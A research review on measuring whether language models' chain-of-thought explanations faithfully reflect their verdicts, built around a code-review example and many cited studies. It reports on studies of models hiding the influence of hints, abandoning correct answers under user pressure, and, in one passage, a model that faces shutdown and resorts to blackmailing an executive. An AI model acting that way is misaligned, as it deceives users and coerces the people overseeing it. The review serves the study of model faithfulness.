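Either sentence is enough to show that the function is wrong. Imagine a model that takes its verdict entirely from the explanation and answers "incorrect" if it finds at least one of them. With $A$ and $B$ standing for the presence of each sentence, its rule is

$$\text{incorrect} \iff A \lor B.$$

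If the researcher deletes either sentence alone, the other remains and the verdict stays the same. Step necessity is therefore zero, even though this model relies only on its explanation. The dependence appears only when the researcher deletes both sentences together.

Basu and Chakraborty consider redundancy and reject it. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone, then step necessity can be at most $1/k$. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which they find absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. As the example shows, two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

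Testing for redundancy therefore requires deleting several sentences together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A four-sentence explanation has 15 possible sets of sentences to delete, and a 12-sentence explanation has 4,095. A practical approach is to group the sentences that support the same claim and delete each group whole, along with any sentence that states the verdict, since the model could otherwise copy it. For `largest`, that means deleting "so the function is incorrect" and every sentence about the starting value and the failing example. If the verdict still doesn't change, the code alone may be enough to produce it, which a question-only control can test.

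### Damage after the answer is settled

An edit may also come after the verdict has been decided. Suppose the model works through `[-3, -1]`, finds that the function returns 0, and settles on "incorrect". It then checks `[2, 5]`, and a researcher damages that check. The verdict stays the same because the earlier steps already decided it, and the model may really have relied on them.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where this happens. They ran the early-answering test after every sentence of the chain of thought and recorded the model's confidence. They placed what they call the commitment boundary at the sentence that raised confidence the most. They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, and excluded cases the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought.

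In gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so most of the change came in a single sentence. The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model. In Gemma-4-26B, it often came 13% to 23% of the way through the chain, while in gpt-oss-20b it came 43% to 68% of the way through. Much of the text after that sentence seemed to question or recheck the answer, but removing that text made little difference.

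Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers on either side of the boundary, using gpt-oss-20b on problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs if the changes came after the boundary, but in only 61% if they came before. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively. The comparison is not quite even, because they removed everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier part, but left the earlier part intact when they altered the later part. The results show that the model can usually keep its answer when the early steps are intact, but not whether intact later steps could make up for errors in the earlier ones.

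There is also evidence that the early steps involved real reasoning. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often reached a different answer with some confidence and later abandoned it. On MATH-500, chains containing such intermediate answers were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to the final answer. This is quite different from a model that settles on an answer before writing its reasons, though an edit near the end would leave the verdict unchanged in both cases. Probes of a model's internal activity may help distinguish the two cases by checking whether the answer was settled before the chain began.

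Position also had an effect in Jia and Mu's data. Damage a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for damage three quarters through. Some of that difference is because an early error has more steps left to affect.

The nearest evidence on code comes from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* by Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), although their models wrote and repaired programs rather than judging them. They collected reasoning from four models on 866 Python tasks, cut it short at various points, and gave what remained to Qwen3-32B with its own reasoning switched off. They then ran Qwen's solutions against tests. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning caused no statistically significant drop in correct solutions for any model or benchmark.

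Qwen needed little help on most of these tasks, so the small drop in its score doesn't show that the second half of the reasoning was unnecessary. Without any reasoning, it solved 71.1% of the problems in HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval. With the full reasoning from its own earlier runs it solved 76.8%, and with half of it 74.2%. The cut therefore removed nearly half of a small gain, and a drop of that size is hard to detect on 164 problems. On MBPP Pro, another set of short programming tasks, the full reasoning added only about two points, so there was even less gain to lose.

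The bug-fixing results show a larger gap between having reasoning and having none. On real bugs from Python projects, Qwen fixed 3.5% without reasoning and 7.7% with either all or the first half of its own earlier reasoning. The first half may often have been enough, since descriptions of the fault tend to come before plans for the repair. With reasoning from two of the other models, though, keeping only the first half lowered Qwen's success rate from 6.5% to 5.2% and from 8.0% to 6.8%. These results show how much the text helped Qwen, but they can't show how far the model that wrote it had relied on it.

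## When the verdict changes after the explanation is edited

Suppose the researcher edits the explanation of `largest` and this time the model switches from "incorrect" to "correct". This may not show that the explanation was the real reason for the first verdict, though it would under the definition of faithfulness that Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use in *LIFT*. They replace one step of a chain of thought with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue from there, and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. A larger fall counts as greater faithfulness. They then trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to score higher. Average scores rose by 48% to 1,722% on arithmetic and yes-or-no questions, none of them about code.

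This probably did not make the models' explanations more accurate. Swaroop and colleagues left out of the training data any continuation that scored below 0.5, because in those the model had typically ignored the planted fact or corrected it. The training therefore favoured continuations in which the planted fact had misled the model. A model trained this way to review code might simply become easier to mislead with a false sentence. The researchers warn that a model trained with their method "could appear more faithful than it is".

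In the earlier calculation, a changed verdict was strong evidence of reliance only because a model that ignored its explanation changed its verdict 5% of the time. Several causes can make that rate much higher.

### Copying the stated answer

Explanations often end by stating the verdict, so a model can take its verdict from the last sentence without using the reasons before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on GSM8K problems with worked solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia altered the first, middle or last third of a solution by swapping operations and raising numbers by one, then gave the model the problem and the altered solution and asked for the answer.

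With the solution intact, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly. Altering the last third cut this to 21%, while altering the first or middle third made almost no difference. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept the rest of the reasoning, altering the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the model's apparent sensitivity to the last steps was therefore sensitivity to the answer line, although the first result would usually be read as showing that the last steps matter most. The 76-point drop comes from 100 problems and the 4-point drop from 300, although the abstract describes the samples as matched. The model did need the solution, since it answered only 6% of the problems correctly without one.

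A more direct test kept all the reasoning correct and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. Across 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from that line 63% of the time and the right answer 28% of the time. In a related test with no answer line, it got 58% right, so it could often have finished the problem itself.

Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong final lines. The percentages are the share of correct answers:

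| Reasoning | Final line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

When the final line was right, wrong reasoning did little harm to accuracy, which is consistent with the models copying that line. But when the final line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger. The models gave the final line more weight than the reasoning, but they did not ignore it.

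The line's position also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when the line was at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when the same kind of line was in a header before the question.

Larger models followed the wrong final line less often. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 followed it in 6% of cases with 14 billion parameters and 1% with 32 billion. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, followed it in 30%. Size is not the only factor, because Qwen3-14B still followed a stronger version of the wrong line 48% of the time.

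The effect on the original test persisted in somewhat larger models. Qwen 2.5-14B lost 17 points when the last third was altered with the answer line included, and 2 points without it. Garcia concludes that this effect disappears at 32 billion parameters, but reports results for that model only without the answer line. Even the smallest model lost only 4 points in that condition, so the conflicting-answer test is better evidence that copying decreases as models get larger.

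None of these experiments used code, but the explanation of `largest` has the same form, because it ends "so the function is incorrect". A model could copy its verdict from those words and ignore everything before them. Its verdict would then stay the same if the researcher made the first sentence false, but change if the researcher changed the ending to "so the function is correct". By the usual reading, the first test would show that the explanation is a rationalization and the second that it is faithful, even though the model copied its verdict from the ending both times.

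Copying is also harder to recognise in code review than in arithmetic. When a model answers 25 after a planted line containing 25, the number almost certainly came from that line. But when the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", a model that abandons "incorrect" always switches to "correct", whether it copied the word, followed the altered reasons or was confused by them. A researcher therefore has to vary the reasons and the stated verdict separately. Garcia proposes that every such study report where the answer appears in the text.

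A model may reason while writing an explanation even if it copies the answer when reading a finished one. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve problems itself, stopped it after the first step and asked for the answer. It could answer only about 4% of the problems it got right with a full solution. The later steps evidently helped it reach the answer, even though a wrong final line could override them afterwards.

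### Deferring to planted text

The model may also follow any text inserted in place of its own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, science and HumanEval, which required the models to write programs rather than judge them. In one example, the inserted reasoning for a question about a polynomial was about photosynthesis.

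When the researchers asked the larger models whether such a text addressed the question, they almost always answered correctly that it did not. But the models often continued the same kind of text when it was placed at the start of their own reasoning. In the worst case, planted text reduced a model's accuracy by 92% relative to its original level. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after a short irrelevant opening, and in 28 the model had continued with the irrelevant topic. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but after wrong or misdirecting reasoning it restored accuracy to at most about half its normal level.

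In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found little sign that four newer open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could tell when their reasoning had been altered. This makes it less likely that models defer to the text only because they can tell that someone else wrote it. The researchers altered half of the chains, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked which ones had changed. On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and they often failed to notice when half the chain was missing. They were no better at detecting changes to their own chains than to another model's. Without the warning, they performed at chance.

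These results offer some support for perturbation tests. If a model treats planted text much as it treats its own, its response to an edit may fairly reflect how it uses its own reasoning. Garcia's results are consistent with this. When Qwen 2.5-3B read its own correct steps followed by a wrong final line, it gave the wrong answer 69% of the time, about as often as with solutions it had not written.

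A model may change its verdict to match a false explanation even if the verdict never depended on the true one. It might judge from `m = 0` that the function is incorrect before it writes anything, then change that verdict when a researcher inserts several confident sentences saying that `m` starts at the first item. Cox and colleagues saw something similar when a misleading chain of thought changed answers that had stayed the same when the original chain was removed. The changed verdict shows that inserted text can override the model's judgement, but not that the model's own explanation had produced that judgement.

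### Text the model would not have written

Some edits produce text that the model would hardly ever write, a problem that Barez and colleagues raised. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial edits with more natural ones. In its main test, models played an email assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

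Some of these sentences were handwritten, others came from other models or from the same model in a different context, and all had effects close to zero. For the natural version, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning many times from the same point and chose continuations that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The two kinds of sentence probably differed in more than naturalness, because a sentence written for that point can refer to details of the plan. Still, a researcher using only the artificial edits would have badly underestimated how much the reasoning mattered.

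Unnatural text can also exaggerate the effect. Swaroop and colleagues discarded training examples that scored above 8 on their measure of faithfulness because the reasoning in them was typically incoherent. A score of 8 means that the edit made the original answer about 3,000 times less likely.

For `largest`, a model with `m = 0` in its prompt would rarely write "`m` starts at the first item". A researcher could, like Macar and colleagues, have the model write the first sentence many times and compare the verdicts that follow different versions. This keeps the text natural, but it works only if some versions misdescribe the line.

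### A verdict that was never firm

A verdict can change without any help from the edit. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers "correct" for a given input. Two independent runs disagree if the first gives "correct" and the second "incorrect", or the other way round, so

$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Two runs on the same input disagree 9.5% of the time if the model gives one of the two verdicts with probability $p = 0.95$, and 49.5% of the time if $p = 0.55$. This disagreement rate is the noise floor for that input. If a study runs each program once before the edit and once after it, about half of the programs at $p = 0.55$ will appear sensitive to the edit even if it does nothing.

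Subtracting the noise floor doesn't fully solve the problem. If the edit changes the probability of "correct" from $p$ to $q$, the chance that the two runs disagree is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

An edit that lowers the probability of the model answering "correct" from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the rate of disagreement only from 49.5% to 50.5%. If the probability before the edit is 0.5, the rate is 50% whatever the edit does. Counting changed verdicts therefore reveals almost nothing about an edit's effect when the model is undecided about the program. Comparing how often the model answers "correct" over many runs of each version is a better test.

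Some researchers remove the randomness by always taking the model's most likely verdict. The number of changed verdicts then depends on how close the probability was to 0.5 before the edit. A shift from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the verdict, but the earlier example's shift from 0.98 to 0.70 does not, even though it is seven times as large. The changed verdicts may therefore come mostly from programs for which the two verdicts were already almost equally likely.

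A model can have good reason to be undecided. Suppose the specification asks for "the largest item of a list of integers" without mentioning empty lists, and the model reviews the repaired function, which starts with `m = items[0]`. The function is right for every list with at least one item, but it raises an error on `[]`. Whether that makes it incorrect depends on what whoever wrote the specification wanted. Python's built-in `max` also raises an error on an empty list, so one reviewer could reasonably approve the function and another reject it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives a probability of 0.55 are right 55% of the time. If specification writers are about evenly divided on such cases, a well-calibrated model should give each verdict a probability close to 0.5, and its verdict should often change from run to run.

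When a function's correctness depends on an unstated assumption, a small edit to the explanation can reasonably change the verdict. If a researcher changes "the list may be empty" to "callers always pass at least one item", the edit supplies the missing assumption, and the model should approve the function. That would be sensible whatever had produced the original verdict. However, the original function with `m = 0` returns the wrong result for `[-3, -1]` whether or not the list may be empty, so the same edit would not justify a different verdict on it.

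An accurate explanation can still leave out how uncertain the verdict was. If the model answers "incorrect" and writes only that the function fails on `[]`, that failure may be the actual basis for its verdict, but the explanation doesn't show that the model nearly answered "correct".

### When the answer departs from the reasoning

A model can also change its answer while its reasoning still supports the old one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. They used a separate run of a language model to identify what each chain of thought concluded, without showing it the question. The questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects and school mathematics, but not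 code review.

When Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer, its reasoning still concluded in favour of that answer about half the time (50.7% of 67 cases on general knowledge and 50.0% of 40 on academic questions). In one case, the model worked out again that the answer was C, wrote that down, and then answered D. With thinking mode off, the corresponding figures were 12.8% and 14.6%, but the model gave up correct answers more than twice as often.

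These cases don't seem to be mistakes by the judge. GPT-4o read 100 of the chains and agreed with the judge on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. There is little evidence from other models. On the academic questions, gpt-oss-20b showed the pattern in 52.9% of only 17 cases.

Li and colleagues also measured the probability of each answer letter immediately after the chain. In 84% of the cases where the chain was right and the answer wrong, the correct letter was still the most likely one, and its average probability was 0.82. They infer that something overrides the chain's conclusion as the model writes its answer, and they suspect the user's wrong suggestion. Some of these wrong answers may be due to chance. If the model samples its answers, it will choose another letter 18% of the time when the correct one has a probability of 0.82, and the researchers included only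 cases where the answer was wrong.

The same thing could happen in a perturbation test on code. After reading "`m` starts at the first item", a model might write that the code sets `m` to 0, conclude again that the function is incorrect, and then answer "correct". A researcher who counts only verdicts would record this as reliance on the explanation. Reading the text after the edit would show that the final verdict contradicts the conclusion the model had just written.

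### Relying on a rationalization

Even when a researcher has excluded all these causes, the explanation may not reveal what shaped it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the experimenters altered the internal activity of R1-Qwen-7B to introduce the concept "antibiotic" after a request for a haiku about a quark. The model wrote in its chain of thought that the user had "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", which never happened, and then produced a haiku about antibiotics. The haiku follows naturally from the false story, though the alteration may also have influenced the haiku directly.

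Macar and colleagues separated these two routes experimentally. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

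They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of this chain, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Since the hint was gone, its influence could only have come through the included text. The model therefore relied on its written reasoning, even though it never stated there why it leaned towards B.

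Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They regard it as a real but biased process, rather than reasons invented after the model settled on B, because the hint seems to influence many small choices along the way. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a model's decision to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Even if the reasoning is real, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the hint, which is a cause of the answer.

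The same method would work on the earlier example, in which the comment "old version, fails tests" led a model to write, falsely, that the loop in the repaired `largest` skips the last item. The researcher deletes the comment, keeps the false sentence and asks for the verdict again. If the model still answers "incorrect", but approves the function when both are removed, the sentence can pass on the comment's influence by itself. A test that treats sensitivity as faithfulness would still give this explanation a high score.

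## Editing the code or the question instead of the explanation

A researcher can edit the program instead of planting text in the explanation, then ask for a new review. The model then writes the whole explanation itself, so the verdict can't come from planted text. These tests show which features of the code a verdict depends on. To assess faithfulness, the researcher also has to check whether the explanation mentions those features.

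### What the verdict should do

Renaming `m` to `best` should leave the verdict on `largest` as "incorrect", and replacing `m = 0` with `m = items[0]` should change it to "correct".

Some edits change the code's behaviour but shouldn't change the verdict. With `m = -1`, the function gives the right result for `[-3, -1]` but still fails on `[-3, -2]`, where it returns -1 instead of -2. The verdict should stay "incorrect", but an explanation that used `[-3, -1]` as its counterexample now needs a different one. A model that repeats the old counterexample probably isn't tracing the edited code.

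An edit that doesn't change the code's behaviour can also reasonably change the verdict if it adds an assumption, such as a comment saying "callers only pass positive numbers". Misleading comments are therefore easier to study in tasks where a comment can't change the right answer, such as predicting what a function returns for a given input.

### How models respond to edited code

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, used that task to test six open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The Python programs came from LiveCodeBench, which draws on programming contests, and CruxEval, a set of short generated functions. The researchers edited the programs in five ways that preserved their behaviour: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons, swapping if-else branches, turning for loops into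 while loops, and unrolling the last steps of a loop.

Average accuracy changed little after renaming, but the set of programs the models got right changed a lot. SemCoder, a model trained to reason about how code runs, answered 48% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly before renaming and 49% after. Yet it solved either the original or a renamed version of 71.6% of the programs. Renaming must therefore have helped it on many programs and hurt it on many others. Random sampling can't explain this, because SemCoder ran at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely next token.

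Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also read the models' explanations and judged that up to 61% of a model's correct predictions were based on flawed reasoning. But they did this for the original programs and did not systematically compare explanations before and after the edits. The changed predictions show that the models depended on the code's surface form, but not whether their explanations were faithful.

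*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on programs from the same two collections. Replacing names with placeholders such as `Var_1` lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CruxEval, where the functions already had uninformative names. Comments that misdescribed the code lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average, and plausible but false hints about the code's behaviour lowered it by about 11.

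These figures come from prompts that asked only for the answer, so there were no explanations to assess. When the models reasoned step by step first, the relative loss in accuracy fell from 24% to 15% with misleading comments and from 20% to 6% with false hints.

Some of the remaining loss may reflect uncertainty about whether to use the comments. When DeepSeek-V3 used a chain of thought, misleading comments lowered its accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 92% to 70%, but telling it to ignore comments raised its accuracy to 82%. Models trained to reason at length differed widely. False hints lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 28 points at its high reasoning setting and DeepSeek-R1's by less than one point.

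In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) came closer to code review by asking ten models to find the faulty line in a program. They inserted single-line faults into 1,307 Python and Java programs and described what each program should do. Because a vague description may leave no clear right answer, they kept a task only if at least one model found the inserted fault. When a model found a fault, they edited the program without changing its behaviour and tested that model again. In a study of 750,013 tasks, the models failed to find the same fault in 78% of cases.

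That figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. The researchers retested only cases where the model had first succeeded, and they don't describe rerunning the unedited programs, so some failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Their filter shows that a model can find the inserted fault, but it doesn't rule out other faults in the program.

One of their examples illustrates the second problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a fault in a program that places queens on a chessboard, but after the researchers added misleading names and a comment, it identified the line `result.append(list())` as the fault. The researchers count this as an error, but in the printed program that line adds an empty list to the results instead of a board, which looks like a real fault. The printed program is abridged, so the full version may differ.

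Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) used both behaviour-preserving and behaviour-changing edits in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. They showed models two Python programs and asked whether the two were equivalent. Some pairs began as identical copies, and every model in the table below judged at least 99% of those correctly. The researchers then made up to five edits to each pair, and the table gives the share of correct verdicts afterwards.

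| Model | Edits preserved behaviour | Edits changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 99.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder labelled nearly every pair equivalent, so it looks almost perfectly robust on the behaviour-preserving edits alone. An unchanged verdict is informative only if the same model changes its verdict when the behaviour changes.

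A correct verdict after a behaviour-changing edit can also mislead. GPT-5.1 recognised only 50.4% of one set of equivalent but differently written program pairs as equivalent. After edits broke the equivalence, it gave the right verdict on 92.6% of these pairs. However, it had already called about half of them "not equivalent" before the edits, so it could be right about those without noticing the change.

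Oza and colleagues read the chains of thought for pairs like these and found that many correct verdicts came with the wrong reason. The models cited the harmless difference between the two algorithms and missed the edit. Such an explanation is wrong about the code but may still be faithful, since the same mistaken belief could also have produced the verdict before the edit.

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assessed models' explanations before and after editing code in ways that preserved its behaviour. They tested ten models on 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of code with known security flaws. A model received credit for detecting a flaw only if it also gave the known cause. After the edits, scores fell by an average of 26.7 points on a 100-point scale that combined missed flaws and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from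 69 to 23.

This shows that surface form affected the models' ability to diagnose flaws. But the score doesn't separate a changed verdict from a changed explanation. It also compares each explanation with the known cause, not with the same model's explanation before the edit. A model that gave the same wrong cause before and after the edit would get no credit either time, even though its explanation was stable.

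### What else the edit may have changed

The most basic problem is that an edit can change a program's behaviour by accident. Researchers usually check for this by running tests, but tests cover only some uses of a program. If a researcher renames the parameter `items` in the function `largest`, calls such as `largest(items=[1, 2])` will fail, but a test that calls `largest([1, 2])` will still pass.

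The edited code may also be unlike anything a programmer would write. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed one variable from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, and SemCoder could no longer predict the function's output. The old name might have helped, or the new one might have interfered. Trying several ordinary names, such as `values` and `numbers`, would help show which.

Some edits make the task harder. An unrolled loop or a block of unused code makes a program longer, so a model that traces it step by step has more chances to make a mistake. If the mistake appears in the model's explanation, the changed verdict is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

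Finally, a model may have seen the original program during training. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska suggest this as one reason why predictions were slightly more stable on CruxEval, which is publicly available. Haroon and colleagues inserted new faults to avoid this problem, but a model that remembers the original program could still find a fault by noticing what has changed. Renaming variables might make the program harder for such a model to recognise. If so, the test has found a real cause of the verdict that the explanation probably omits, but that cause is the model's memory of the program rather than the variable names. Repeating the test on newly written programs would help to distinguish the effect of memory from that of the names.

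### Removing the cause that the explanation names

A more direct test of an explanation is to remove the cause it gives and ask for a new review. For `largest`, the cause given is `m = 0`, so the researcher changes that line to `m = items[0]`. If the verdict changes to "correct", the original verdict evidently depended on that line. If the verdict is still "incorrect" and the explanation is still that `m` starts at 0, the explanation doesn't match the edited code. If the verdict is still "incorrect" but the reason is different, the researcher has to check whether the new reason is true.

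Suppose the function has two defects:

```python
def largest(items):
    m = 0
    for x in items[:-1]:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The loop now skips the last item, so the function returns 1 for `[1, 5]`. Changing only the starting value doesn't repair it:

| Starting value | Items in the loop | Right verdict | Fault to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0` | all but the last | incorrect | either or both |
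| `items[0]` | all but the last | incorrect | the skipped item |
| `0` | all | incorrect | the starting value |
| `items[0]` | all | correct | none |

A careful model would keep its verdict after the first repair but change its explanation. Its original explanation could be faithful even if it mentioned only the starting value, because the model might have stopped looking after finding one fault. A researcher who recorded only the unchanged verdict would wrongly conclude that the starting value had not affected the original verdict.

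The fully repaired version is the most informative. If the model still rejects it and gives a new, false reason, the verdict may come from something that none of its explanations mention. For example, if the comment "old version, fails tests" appears above the code, a model might give a new reason for rejecting the code after every repair. Deleting the comment would test whether it was causing the rejections.

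Security research provides many similar comparisons, because developers' fixes leave a vulnerable and a patched version of the same function. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) describes a common way to score these pairs, based on whether the model judges both versions correctly, calls both vulnerable, calls both safe, or gets both wrong. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4, using a chain of thought, called both versions vulnerable in 54% of pairs and judged both correctly in 13%.

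GPT-4's explanations might show that it had not ignored the patches in that 54%. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* examines a case in which a variable was too small to hold the length of a long message, and the patch gave it a larger type. GPT-4o still called the patched function vulnerable, but for a new reason. It said that the function might run out of memory and then use an invalid pointer. This concern was sensible given the code GPT-4o saw, but a helper function it had not seen prevents the problem by stopping the program.

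When a model still calls patched code vulnerable, *VulInstruct* (2025) proposes reading the explanation before scoring the verdict. If the explanation cites the original flaw, the answer is wrong. If it cites only other issues, a lenient version of the test accepts the answer, while a strict version has the model judge the code again, with an instruction to disregard those issues. The strict version suits programs with two defects, but the instruction may push the model towards calling the code safe. Giving the same instruction with the unpatched code would help check this.

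Lu and colleagues applied a similar test to 114 real vulnerabilities and their patches. Even strong models such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 gave sound answers for both the vulnerable and patched code in fewer than 30% of pairs. They conclude that a model that identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. This doesn't follow, because the other pairs include those where the model missed the vulnerability. For example, a model that identified 40% of the vulnerabilities and handled both versions correctly in 28% of pairs would have understood the patches for 70% of the vulnerabilities it identified.

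These pairs are also hard to use for measuring faithfulness because a patch removes the true cause of the vulnerability, whereas testing an explanation requires removing the cause the model named. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`, when the real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`. A researcher could test that explanation by making the `sprintf` call safe and leaving the real flaw in place. If the model then approved the function, it would be wrong about the code, but its first explanation would have correctly identified what its verdict depended on.

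### Comparing what matters with what the explanation mentions

Removing the stated cause can't reveal causes that the explanation leaves out. To find those, researchers have to edit other parts of the input too. Such edits are often called counterfactual, because they show what the model would have answered if one thing had been different.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit each concept in a question, such as a person's age or job. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender.

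They define the causal effect of a concept $C$ as the average change in the model's answers when its value $c$ is replaced with each alternative $c'$ in a set $\mathbb{C}'$:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the edited one, and $Y$ is the answer. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are, and is zero if the edit changes nothing. The explanation-implied effect, $EE(x, C)$, is how often the model's explanations say that the concept influenced the answer, averaged over the original and edited questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

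$$F(x) = \operatorname{corr}\big(CE(x, \cdot),\, EE(x, \cdot)\big).$$

A high score means the explanations tend to mention the concepts that matter most and omit those that matter least. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the concepts and write the edits, and collected 50 answers to each question. They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 about medicine, but none about code. On the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this ranking could easily be wrong.

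The results for individual concepts are more useful. On one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

For a code review, the concepts might be the starting value of `m`, the items in the loop, the variable names and any comments. If deleting the comment "old version, fails tests" often changes the model's verdict but its explanations never mention the comment, they omit something that influences the verdict.

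One weakness of the definition when applied to code is that it averages the causal effect over alternatives that can differ greatly. Changing `m = 0` to `m = items[0]` repairs the function, while changing it to `m = -1` does not. Averaging them makes the starting value look less important than it is, so the researcher should also report each edit separately.

The other weakness appears when the function has two defects. Repairing only one leaves the function incorrect, so a good reviewer would keep its verdict, and each defect would seem to have little effect. An explanation that correctly named both could then receive a low score. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several at once, which here means repairing both defects together.

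### Asking the opposite question

A researcher can also keep the facts the same and reverse the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself unless X and Y are at the same latitude.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly said no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked the reverse, it often said no again, arguing that comparing places on different continents had little meaning. Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, but the model answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs for the first question and 126 of 200 for the second.

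The main test used 4,834 pairs, none about code, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and the favoured answer had to be wrong for the question it did worse on. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

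Ambiguous questions had made earlier estimates much higher, ranging from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter. They also considered whether the wording of a question might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case both explanations could be honest. In the eight models with enough cases to compare, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, which different recall can't explain. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that these factual changes look selective, but this evidence is weaker. They describe their measure as one of consistent behaviour, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

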